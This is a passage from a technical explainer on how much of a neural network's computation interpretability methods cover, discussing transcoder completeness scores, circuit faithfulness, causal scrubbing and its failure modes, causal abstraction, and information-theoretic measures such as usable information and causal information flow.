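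| Dictionary, 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, but the replacement scores are far apart. Path length probably explains most of the gap. If every node receives 80% of its input from explained sources, a two-step path is explained 64% of the way back on average, and a four-step path 41%. For another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Raising each completeness score to the power of the average path length gives 0.60 (0.80^2.3) and 0.40 (0.78^3.7), close to the reported replacement scores.

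The full graph can have millions of edges for a short prompt, which is too many to read. Researchers therefore prune it and study a version that is less complete than the one the method computes. On one prompt, the graph had a completeness score of 0.87 when pruned to 236 nodes, and 0.70 when the default setting pruned it to 55.

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph includes the information that moves from one position to another but not the reason the model moved it, and neither score measures this omission. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a prompt that introduces "The National Digital Analytics Group" and begins its abbreviation with "(N", which the model completes with "DAG". The word "National" had very little influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it mainly affected where the model attended.

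In the "Mary" circuit, four of the heads steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. A graph that freezes the attention patterns could show the model copying "Mary" to the output, but not why it copied "Mary" instead of "John". Ameisen and colleagues note that researchers can study how attention patterns form as a separate step, through the queries and keys that determine them.

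A high score also describes the corrected replacement, which may not work the same way as the model. To check this, the researchers changed activations in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graph's predictions were more useful for individual features. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. A completeness score of 0.80 therefore means that errors supply about a fifth of the input to the nodes that matter, in a version of the model that may use different mechanisms. It doesn't mean that the graph contains 80% of the model's causal paths.

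### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Searching for better circuits helps only if better circuits get higher scores. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using four tasks in pretrained language models, including the "Mary" task, and ten in small models with known mechanisms. For each task, the paper compared pairs of circuits of the same size, so that neither had an advantage from containing more of the model.

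They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely the circuit's whole output distribution matched the model's. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model, except on one task, where they measured how often its answer was correct. They counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the one with higher faithfulness did worse on the second measure.

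Four automatic methods supplied the circuits: edge attribution patching (EAP), its variant EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP. For the four pretrained-model tasks, the table gives the share of pairs that were misranked and, in brackets, how many percentage points worse the preferred circuit was on average in those pairs. The columns differ in what replaced the signals outside the circuit when the researchers measured faithfulness.

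| Method | Resampled values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Faithfulness measured with zeros was only a little better than chance at choosing the better circuit, since a coin toss would misrank at most about half of the pairs. It did much better with resampled values, and its mistakes were usually small. Some disagreement is also expected, because a small change in probabilities can alter the top answer, while a large change elsewhere may not.

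Geng and colleagues attribute the mistakes partly to the test itself. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit may score higher because the replacements disrupt it less. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and restored some of the model's original signals outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, they found signals that, when restored, reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

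This is good evidence that the replaced signals can cause a wrong ranking. It doesn't show how often they do, because the researchers chose pairs with persistent mistakes and tried up to 50 restorations on each. They also judged which circuit was better by running each one with resampled signals around it. This tests how well a circuit reproduces the model's answers under those conditions, but the model may still reach its answers by another route.

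### Assumptions that papers leave out

A causal claim about a circuit depends on assumptions that the circuit's score can't confirm. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists three for activation patching: the components under study account for all the causal paths ("circuit completeness"), patching doesn't activate dormant paths, and the chosen measure of behaviour captures the property of interest.

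One study examined ten papers on circuits, SAEs, probes and related methods to see whether they stated assumptions of this kind. None had a section on them, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim required, and three more did so partially. The papers were chosen deliberately and coded by one person, so the counts don't estimate how common the practice is.

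A larger check of 30 papers also found no section on assumptions, but it adds little evidence because the two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section is unlikely to appear. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions (kappa = 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

Lin and Liu criticise the "Mary" paper, by Wang and colleagues, for not stating that its circuit exhausts all the causal paths. That seems harsh, since Wang and colleagues defined a test for missing components and reported that their circuit failed the hardest version. They did much of what Lin and Liu recommend: state the assumptions behind a causal claim, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed.

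## Causal scrubbing as a test of completeness

An inspector who suspects that a circuit is missing something usually can't test every combination of its parts. Causal scrubbing replaces this search with one experiment, which simultaneously randomises everything the explanation leaves out and measures how well the network still performs. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) so that ablations would follow automatically from the explanation. Until then, researchers had mostly designed new ablations for each claim and relied on their own judgement to interpret the results.

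### The procedure

The inspector first writes the explanation down in three parts:

- *The model's graph, G.* Its nodes are computations, and its edges show which results feed into which. The inspector may split or merge computations as long as G gives the same output as the model on every input in the dataset.
- *The interpretation graph, I.* Its nodes compute things a person can understand, such as whether a number is greater than 3.
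- *The correspondence.* It pairs each node of I with a different node of G. Every edge in I must also exist in G.

The inspector believes that any node of G without a partner in I doesn't matter. The inspector doesn't have to specify how an activation encodes a value. The test depends only on which inputs give an interpretation node the same value, because the matching activations should then be interchangeable.

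The test works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input x from the dataset and start at the output node.
2. For each node that feeds into the current one and has a partner in I, draw a new input that gives the partner the same value as x does. Then repeat the procedure from that node, with the new input as its reference.
3. For all the other nodes that feed into the current one, draw a single random input without any restriction and use their values on it.
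4. Compute the current node from the collected values. At the network's input, where there is nothing further back, use the current reference input.
5. Score the final output against the correct answer for the original x, and average over many choices of x.

Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that receives three numbers. One node tests whether the first number is greater than 3, another tests whether the second is, and the output depends on whether either test succeeds. If x is (5, 6, 7), the first node can take its value from the input (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3. The second node must take its value from a separately drawn input, such as (1, 9, 2). A third node, which the explanation leaves out, can take its value from any input. The output then combines values from several unrelated inputs, but it should still be correct if the explanation is.

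The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives a further reason to resample activations instead of setting them to zero. If a network switches to a backup whenever a component's activation is zero, setting it to zero barely reduces performance, so the component seems irrelevant. Replacing the activation with its value on another input leaves the backup inactive, so performance falls.

The appendix also proves that the procedure randomises the inputs as much as the explanation allows. Each node still receives a realistic combination of the values that the explanation says it uses, but any other link between those values is lost. This makes causal scrubbing a test of completeness. If the inspector has overlooked two redundant paths, the test randomises both, so neither can compensate for the other.

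### The example network

Suppose the inspector's explanation of the example network is that only A matters. The test takes A from an input with the same X, but takes B from any input, so B is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When X is 1, A is 1 and the output is right whatever B is. When X is 0, the output is wrong whenever B happens to be 1:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = P(X = 0) \times P(B = 1) = \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

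Setting B to zero or to its mean would not reveal the omission, because the output would still be right. If the explanation includes both A and B, the test takes both from inputs with the same X, and the output is always right.

Researchers usually report the share of performance recovered, which they calculate like the recovered loss of a sparse autoencoder but with a different baseline:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{random} - L_{scrubbed}}{L_{random} - L_{model}}$$

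L_model is the loss of the intact model and L_scrubbed is its loss during the test. L_random is the loss after the researchers shuffle the correct answers among the inputs, so that the model's outputs have nothing to do with them. The result can be negative or exceed 100%, so it isn't a true fraction. With the share of wrong outputs as the loss, the example network gives:

| Nodes in the explanation | Wrong outputs | Recovered |
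|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 0% |
| A alone | 25% | 50% |
| B alone | 25% | 50% |
| A and B | 0% | 100% |

The score also depends on whether the omitted nodes share a random input. The earlier network outputs 1 if the first two of its four copies of X are both 1, or the last two are. If an explanation leaves out the second pair, scrubbing makes a quarter of outputs wrong when that pair shares a random input, but only an eighth when each copy gets its own. *Causal scrubbing* treats shared and separate inputs as testing slightly different claims. The standard procedure uses a shared input for all the omitted nodes that feed into the same node.

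Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the explanation includes every path. If Y were the majority vote of A, B and C, an explanation with only A and B would pass, because the test randomises C while keeping A and B correct, and those two always outvote C. The subset test by Wang and colleagues would detect the omission, since removing A leaves the network with two correct votes and the circuit with only one.

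### A model that checks parentheses

In one of its two case studies, Redwood Research used a small transformer that judges whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. A balanced string has as many opening as closing parentheses and never closes one that isn't open. The researchers had already studied the model by hand and believed that two attention heads checked that the counts were equal and that the string began with an opening parenthesis, while a third checked the nesting.

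They tested this explanation, then made it more specific by adding claims about where the heads get their information. The intact model has a loss of 0.0003, and shuffling the answers raises it to 4.30.

| Explanation | Loss | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| What each of the three heads checks | 0.30 | 93% |
| Also how the first two heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% |
| Also how the third head gets its information | 0.68 | 84% |
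| Both additions together | 1.22 | 72% |

More specific explanations allow more replacements, and testing the last one combined up to 51 inputs in a single run, so small mistakes add up. The researchers concluded that they had missed some paths or slightly misidentified some features.

The 72% is less impressive than it looks. Because 26% of the strings were balanced, a program that ignored the string and always predicted a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of 0.573, less than half of 1.22, and would recover about 87% on the same scale. After publication, one of the researchers pointed out the difference in the losses and acknowledged that the results should probably have included it.

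The comparison is somewhat unfair to the explanation because the model is extremely confident. With shuffled answers, it is wrong on 39% of strings and its loss is 4.30, so the average loss per mistake is about 11. In the test of the full explanation, the model was still right on 82% of strings, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". The researcher expected that reducing the model's confidence would bring its loss well below that of the constant guess. That is plausible, since the model clearly kept some information about the strings, but an inspector still can't read 72% as the share of the mechanism that the explanation covers.

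### Induction heads

The other case study was a language model with two layers of attention and no MLPs. Two heads in its second layer are induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. For example, when the first token of a two-token name appears again, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and copies that token.

An attention head weights earlier positions by comparing the current position's query with their keys. In the usual explanation, an induction head's query comes from the current token and its value from the token to be copied. Its key comes from a first-layer head that records the previous token.

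*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests the three parts of this explanation separately and then together. The loss is 0.160 for the intact model, which is set as 100%, and 0.213 when both induction heads receive activations from another text, which is set as 0%. The researchers used only passages ending in tokens after which induction tends to help.

| Explanation | Query | Key | Value | All three |
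|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the average attention of first-layer heads to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Simplify three of those heads and randomise the fourth's attention | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
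| Add exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The usual explanation recovered 90% when the researchers tested the value alone, but only 35% when they tested all three parts together. It had omitted information from several other heads in the first layer. The fourth version scored highest because it left four heads untouched, so it explained little about what they did. The researchers preferred the fifth version, which scored five percentage points lower but explained more of the mechanism by treating three of those heads as if they attended only to the current token.

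The percentages from the two case studies aren't comparable. The 14% that the fifth version failed to recover is a loss of only 0.007, because the scale runs from 0.160 to 0.213. The 28% that the full explanation of the parenthesis checker failed to recover is a loss of 1.22.

### False explanations that pass

More accurate explanations often score better under causal scrubbing. Researchers who later tested the method on artificial networks built one that added four digits in a fixed order, then tried explanations with all 24 possible orders. The more of the order an explanation got wrong, the worse it generally scored. Swapping the first two digits made no difference, as expected, because their sum stays the same. However, the method can accept explanations that are vague or false.

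An explanation can pass by making few claims. For the example network, an interpretation graph with a single node that computes X scores 100% without identifying any path. An explanation that copies the whole network also scores 100%. The method can't tell whether a network compares two positive numbers directly or compares their reciprocals, unless the interpretation graph breaks the calculation into steps. A coverage claim based on causal scrubbing therefore has to include the interpretation graph as well as the score.

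The method also can't separate features that always coincide on the dataset. The researchers first assumed that two of the parenthesis heads checked only for equal counts, which recovered 88%. Adding the check for an opening parenthesis at the start raised the score to 93%, but the first result hadn't shown that a check was missing. If a feature is so specific that only the reference input has a particular value, the test replaces that input's activation with itself and provides no evidence.

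Mechanisms that lower performance can hide an omission. For example, a model might have a useful rule and a second mechanism that suppresses the rule, which helps where the rule doesn't apply but does harm where it does. Suppose that on inputs where the rule applies, it adds 10 to the model's score, an undiscovered mechanism adds 3 and the suppression subtracts 3, so the intact model scores 10. Suppose also that the explanation includes only the rule. If the two omitted mechanisms contribute nothing on average once randomised, the scrubbed model also scores 10, and the explanation appears complete when it isn't.

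Resampling related activations separately can even improve performance. *Causal scrubbing* gives the example of a noise term split into two parts. If the parts are equal halves of the same noise e, their sum has the variance of e. If the test takes the second half from another input, with noise e′, the variance is halved:

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\tfrac{e}{2} + \tfrac{e'}{2}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(e)$$

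The scrubbed model then makes smaller errors than the real one, which can offset the effect of missing a useful mechanism in the explanation. Something similar happened with the parenthesis checker, where one version of the explanation recovered 77%. When the researchers split the third head's input into several terms and resampled them separately, the score rose to 84%, even though the explanation had become more specific. They judged the improvement unjustified because mixing the terms had obscured signals that a string was unbalanced.

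Errors on different inputs can also cancel. One of the artificial networks tested adds up a list of numbers but always gives a total 2 too high. The last number is either 1 or −1. A false explanation leaves it out, so the test replaces it at random. In half the cases the number doesn't change and the error stays at 2. In a quarter, −1 becomes 1 and the error rises to 4. In the remaining quarter, 1 becomes −1 and the error falls to 0. The average is still 2, so the explanation recovers 100%, even though the last number affects every answer.

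Comparing the losses input by input would expose this mistake. A reader of *Causal scrubbing* suggested going further and comparing the scrubbed outputs with the model's own. In reply, one of the researchers described a model that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x). An explanation with only the first term matches the model's output on every input, but leaves out two mechanisms that cancel. Comparing outputs also forces an explanation to account for random variation that may not matter.

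An explanation can even give the scrubbed model information that the real model lacks. The appendix describes a guessing game with easy and hard rounds, which are equally common:

| Round | Correct guess | Wrong guess | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The answer is 0 or 1, and the model can't work out which. It guesses in easy rounds, for an average of 0.5, and outputs "I don't know" in hard ones. Its overall average is 0.25. According to a false explanation, the model guesses in easy rounds but works out the answer in hard ones.

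In a hard round, the test picks another input that should produce the same output according to this explanation. Half the time, that input is an easy round in which the model happened to guess the required answer, so the scrubbed model averages 5 in hard rounds. In easy rounds, half of its guesses become "I don't know", which lowers the average to 0.25. Its overall average is 2.625, more than ten times the real model's. A difference that large would make an inspector suspicious, but a smaller one could offset the effect of a missing mechanism.

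### The proposed repair

To catch such mistakes, Redwood Research proposed an adversary who tries to change the score by making the explanation more specific. An explanation determines which activations the test may swap. The adversary offers a second explanation, and the test makes only the swaps that both allow. If the score changes considerably, the original explanation ignored something important. In the example with scores of 10, 3 and −3, the adversary could add the suppressing mechanism, and the score would fall to 7, showing that something that contributed 3 was missing.

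This wouldn't expose the false explanation of the network that adds up numbers. Random swaps raise the last number as often as they lower it, whichever inputs the adversary leaves interchangeable, so the average error remains 2. A stricter adversary could choose the worst allowed swap instead of drawing one at random. Always replacing the last number with 1 gives an error of 4 when it was −1 and 2 when it was already 1. The average rises to 3, and the explanation fails the test.

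The researchers did not report an automated version of the adversary. They came closest in the parenthesis study, where they noted that an adversary could insist on resampling the third head's terms together, which would bring the score back down from 84% to 77%. The main obstacle to a general version was that the adversary might need to rewrite the model as a different but equivalent graph, and nobody knew how to combine two explanations with incompatible graphs. The Alignment Research Center had worked on this problem for some time without solving it.

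According to the appendix, probably no efficient test could reject every false explanation. The appendix treats an explanation as an argument that later evidence can overturn, unlike a mathematical proof. An inspector who relies on causal scrubbing can say that an explanation has passed the tests so far, but not that it is complete.

### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing mostly makes swaps that shouldn't affect performance. Causal abstraction, a related approach, also makes swaps that should change the output and checks whether it changes as predicted. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents the approach as a general theory that covers causal scrubbing, activation patching and several other methods. The theory defines when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network.

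The basic test is an interchange intervention. The inspector patches an activation in the network, makes the corresponding change in the simple algorithm and compares the two outputs. Suppose the algorithm for the example network is Y = A. If the inspector runs the network on X = 1 but patches in the value of A from X = 0, the algorithm predicts 0, but the network still outputs 1. The prediction is right for the other three combinations of inputs, so it fails a quarter of the time, the same failure rate as causal scrubbing gives for this explanation.

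The approach can find the missing voter that causal scrubbing overlooked. When Y is the majority vote of A, B and C, the inspector can produce A = 0 and B = 1 in two ways:

- Run the network on X = 1 and take A from X = 0. C is 1, so the output is 1.
- Run the network on X = 0 and take B from X = 1. C is 0, so the output is 0.

A and B have the same values in both cases, but the outputs differ. An algorithm that uses only A and B can't be right both times, so something else must also affect the output.

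Geiger and colleagues also point out that researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because they have its weights and can calculate everything it does. They still lack an account that people can understand, and neither causal abstraction nor causal scrubbing produces one. Both methods need a candidate explanation to test. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes this as a limitation of causal abstraction, since an inspector who tests the wrong candidates may never find the structure that is actually there.

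### Later verdicts and successors

Within a few months, Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing, wrote in a comment on Redwood Research's original post that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret the scores. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%. The team was getting lower scores, and he thought those explanations might be good enough for practical use or so incomplete as to be nearly useless.

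In a later review, he still considered it the most reasonable available measure of how much an explanation covers. He thought its main contribution was to show how poor existing explanations were, and this led the team to stop working on interpretability. He believed that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of anything but a toy model, and didn't expect anyone to. He recommended judging methods by whether they help with practical tasks, much as Nanda's team at Google DeepMind later decided to do.

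Shlegeris suspected that few researchers had adopted causal scrubbing because it was awkward to implement and made their explanations look bad. It can also be slow, because it visits each node once for every path from that node to the output. The researchers confirmed that its running time can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation graph.

The replies to his review were more favourable. One researcher had used causal scrubbing on small models trained to do modular arithmetic and found that the existing explanation held up well. Others had used it to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. These successes all involved very small models, which fits Shlegeris's view. Another commenter worried that the test was too strict about what counts as a real circuit. That strictness is appropriate for an inspector who wants to claim complete coverage, although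 a rough explanation may still be useful for other purposes.

While working at Redwood, Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the "Mary" paper, applied causal scrubbing to the circuit it describes. He left all the MLPs intact and randomised every attention path outside the circuit. Shlegeris described the team's results for this task as mediocre.

Later researchers have mostly borrowed parts of the idea. One of the developers of ACDC, an automatic method for finding circuits, said that causal scrubbing partly inspired it. ACDC needs only a task and a measure of performance, so researchers can use it to find a candidate circuit and then use causal scrubbing to test what they think each part does.

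Causal scrubbing doesn't penalise circuits for including parts they don't need. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests for such parts. For two published circuits, removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how well they approximated the model.

*ScrubID identifiability aware auditing for mechanistic interpretability*, an undated paper, addresses the problem that several circuits can be almost equally faithful. It proposes three scores, which measure how much such circuits disagree, how much the result changes when researchers repeat the search, and how inconsistently the circuits identify a component as necessary. The paper tests these scores on artificial networks with deliberate redundancy and on language-model tasks, including the "Mary" task and induction.

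## Why information and causation give different answers

In the example network, a probe can recover X perfectly from node C, although changing C never affects the output. A description of what the network represents should include C, but an explanation of how it produces its output can omit C. Reading every layer, explaining the variance and listing the features all concern the information in the activations, while accounting for causal paths concerns how the activations affect the output. Researchers can measure both in bits, and the two measurements differ even in this small network.

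### How much information a layer holds

Suppose an inspector wants to know some property T, such as whether a statement is false. The entropy of T measures the inspector's uncertainty before reading anything. The mutual information between T and the activations R is the average amount by which knowing R reduces that uncertainty:

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t), \qquad I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

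H(T | R) is the uncertainty about T that remains once the inspector knows R. In the example network, X is a fair bit, so its entropy is 1 bit. A always equals X, so reading A leaves no uncertainty about X, and the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Reading N leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

The data-processing inequality states that no calculation on R can increase this quantity. For any function c:

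$$I(T;\,c(R)) \le I(T;R)$$

Every layer is a function of the input, so no layer can hold more information about a property than the input does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that it can't hold less either, under a mild assumption. They studied BERT, an earlier language model, and assumed that no two sentences produce exactly the same activations. Someone with unlimited computing power could then work backwards from the activations to the sentence S:

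$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S)$$

The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal. The assumption is plausible because there are far more possible vectors than sentences, though this argument doesn't account for rounding. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) defends the assumption for the map from prompts to hidden states, even though some components of a transformer can lose information on their own. It also cites a proof for untrained transformers with random weights.

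If coverage meant mutual information, an inspector could achieve complete coverage by reading a single layer, or just the prompt. The prompt and the fixed weights determine what the model computes, so even whether the model is about to lie would count as information in the prompt. In the "Mary" sentence, the activation at the last position might determine the whole text long before the late layer that copies the name there, although no realistic probe could find the name in it.

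Researchers can't measure mutual information directly in a real model, so they train a probe, and its accuracy sets a lower limit on the mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the inspector should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. They reject the selectivity check, which favours probes that are bad at learning arbitrary labels, because in terms of information there is no difference between a probe that learns a task and a representation that encodes it.

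Their measurements show how much the probe matters. They trained deep probes to identify parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT's activations or fastText vectors, which represent a word the same way in every context. Since the word can in principle be recovered from BERT's activations, BERT must hold at least as much information as fastText. In English, uncertainty about the part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, as expected. In Turkish, it fell from 3.03 bits to 0.36 with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, which would be impossible if the probes were perfect. BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages. The researchers attributed this to limited training data and recommended that future work study how easily a probe can extract information, rather than how much information there is.

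### Information that a given reader can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information that accounts for the reader's computational limits. For example, intercepted encrypted messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would break the code, but they are useless to someone who can't break it.

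Their definition starts from a class of readers, 𝒱, such as all linear probes. A reader f takes an activation r and gives a probability for each possible value t of the property:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[r](t)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R)$$

Here "inf" is the best average score the class can achieve, and ∅ means the reader receives no activation and has to predict from overall frequencies. The difference is the usable information. If 𝒱 contains every possible reader, the usable information equals the mutual information.

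Mutual information can be larger than usable information, as a simple cipher shows. Suppose a network stores X in two nodes, P and Q. P is a random bit that comes with the input, and Q equals P when X is 0 and differs from P when X is 1. The four combinations of P and Q are equally common. The pair determines X, so their mutual information with X is 1 bit. A logistic regression, the standard linear probe, turns a weighted sum of P and Q into a probability. It gets its best average score by answering 50% every time, so the usable information for this probe is 0. A probe that can also compute (P − Q)² recovers X every time and gets the full bit. The result also depends on the scoring rule, since a linear probe that only had to place a threshold could get three of the four combinations right.

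If the network's next layer computes (P − Q)² and stores the result in a node, the usable information for a linear probe rises from 0 bits to 1 bit between the layers. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality because the calculation makes existing information more usable without adding any.

Any claim of coverage based on usable information is therefore relative to the reader. A more powerful class of readers can find at least as much information, provided it can also guess from overall frequencies. But Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate from samples becomes less reliable with a more complex class and more reliable with more data. An inspector with only a few confirmed lies can't solve the problem by choosing the most powerful probe.

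If the readers are linear and their predictions follow a bell curve of fixed width, usable information equals the share of variance that the best reader explains, multiplied by the total variance. A sparse autoencoder's decoder is one such reader, predicting the activations from the sparse code.

A high decoding score doesn't mean that a property makes up much of the activation. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) used a speech model's activations to identify the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. They point out that these scores don't show which of the two shapes the representation more. To compare the two, they predict the activations from named properties and measure how much the error rises when they leave one out. They acknowledge that this still doesn't show what the model uses.

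### Causal information flow

Two parts of a system can share information without passing any to each other, because both may have received it from a common source. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, which a journal published in 2008, compare the problem to following the water in a river. Researchers add a dye that isn't normally there and see where it turns up. In a network, they can set a node to a value, regardless of what the rest of the network would have made it, and see what changes. The information flow from A to Y is:

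$$I(A \to Y) = \sum_a p(a) \sum_y p(y \mid do(a)) \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid do(a))}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\, p(y \mid do(a'))}$$

Here do(a) means setting A to a, and p(a) is how often A has that value in normal operation. As *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) notes, replacing do(a) with an observation of a turns the formula back into mutual information.

In the example network, Y always equals X, and so do A, B and C. Observing any one of them removes all uncertainty about Y, so each shares 1 bit with it. To find the flow from A, the inspector sets it instead:

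- With A set to 0, the output depends on B, which still equals X. Y is therefore 1 half the time.
- With A set to 1, Y is always 1.
- Each setting has a weight of one half, so overall Y is 1 with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾.

The formula amounts to taking the entropy of the output across both settings and subtracting the average entropy within each. If H(p) is the entropy of a bit that is 1 with probability p, then:

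$$I(A \to Y) = H(\tfrac34) - \left[\tfrac12 H(\tfrac12) + \tfrac12 H(1)\right] = 0.811 - [0.5 + 0] = 0.311 \text{ bits}$$

B plays the same role as A, so its flow is the same. Whatever value the inspector gives C, Y is still 1 half the time, so C's flow is H(½) − H(½) = 0. To find the joint flow from A and B, the inspector sets them together in the combinations that normally occur, both 0 half the time and both 1 half the time. Each setting determines Y, so the joint flow is H(½) − 0 = 1 bit.

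The last column of the table gives the flows in the altered network, where Y is a copy of C:

| Node | Mutual information with Y, either network | Flow to Y, original | Flow to Y, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 0.31 | 0 |
| B | 1 bit | 0.31 | 0 |
| C | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |
| N | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B together | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |

Only the information flow distinguishes the two networks, because it depends on what would happen if the nodes took other values.

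The flows from A and B add up to 0.62 bits, less than their joint flow of 1 bit. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) explains that flows defined by setting values can't be expected to add up the way mutual information does. An inspector therefore can't measure nodes one by one and treat the total as the share of the computation covered. The joint flow also depends on which combinations of values the inspector sets. If the inspector set all four combinations of A and B with equal probability, Y would be 1 in three of them and the joint flow would be H(¾), or 0.81 bits.

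The flow from A changes again if the inspector holds B fixed. When B is 0, the output copies A and the flow is 1 bit. When B is 1, the output is always 1 and the flow is 0, so the average is 0.5 bits. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) points out that the result depends on which other nodes the inspector controls, and that measuring a direct effect requires blocking every indirect route.

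This matters when a network repairs itself. In the version where B is X minus A, the flow from A alone is 0 because B compensates for changes in A, but the flow is 1 bit when B is held at its normal value of 0.

A causal link can also exist between variables that share no information. Ay and Polani describe a network that copies a random bit into two nodes and outputs 1 only if the copies differ. They never differ, so the output is always 0 and shares no information with the original bit. But if someone holds one copy fixed, changing the original bit changes the output, and the information flow is 1 bit. A neural network could contain a check of this kind that never triggers on any input the inspector observes.

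*Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) studies a different causal version of mutual information, which compares the output's normal entropy with its entropy after an intervention. For A, this measure gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits instead of 0.31, so a figure in bits means little unless the inspector also names the measure.

### Four combinations

A reader may or may not be able to decode X from part of a network, and that part may or may not affect the output. The example network contains three of these four combinations. The fourth occurs in a network that stores X in the nodes P and Q and outputs 1 when they differ.

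| | Affects the output | Doesn't affect the output |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe recovers X | A and B | C |
| A linear probe doesn't recover X | P and Q | N |

An inspector would miss the effect of P and Q by using the wrong causal test, as well as by using the wrong probe. Setting P alone leaves Q random, so the output is still 1 half the time and the flow is 0. The inspector has to set both P and Q to detect the full bit.

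Nobody knows how common such codes are. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small networks that were trained to repeat sequences and stored them in a nonlinear form, but it reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly. This is only weak evidence that pretrained models lack nonlinear codes, because most methods look for linear ones. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found that nonlinear interventions worked best in a fairly early layer and linear ones worked best later. The paper suggests that early and middle layers may store information less linearly.

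There is much more evidence of information that probes can decode but a model doesn't seem to use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small models trained on balanced brackets. Probes could read how deeply a bracket was nested, even in strings unlike those in training, but removing the directions the probes used had almost no effect on the models' behaviour.

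### Counting shapes in images

Huang and Chang (2025) found both mismatches in a single model, a 12-layer vision transformer they trained to count black shapes in simple images (*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*). The model divides an image into patches and processes a vector for each patch, plus one for an extra token called CLS. The CLS vector collects information about the whole image and determines the answer. The model learned to count from one to ten shapes without error.

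To test which activations affected the model's answer, the researchers used pairs of images, such as one with a square and a rectangle and another with only the square. They copied the activation at the square's patch from the first image into the run on the second. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though both images had a square at that patch. Copying in the opposite direction changed the answer from 2 to 1. They also trained linear probes to read the total count from individual vectors.

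| Activation | Probe's accuracy on the count | Effect of patching on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shape patches, middle layers | Low | Changes it |
| Shape patches, final layers | Above 90% | None |
| CLS, middle layers | Above 90% | None |
| CLS, final layers | Above 90% | Changes it |

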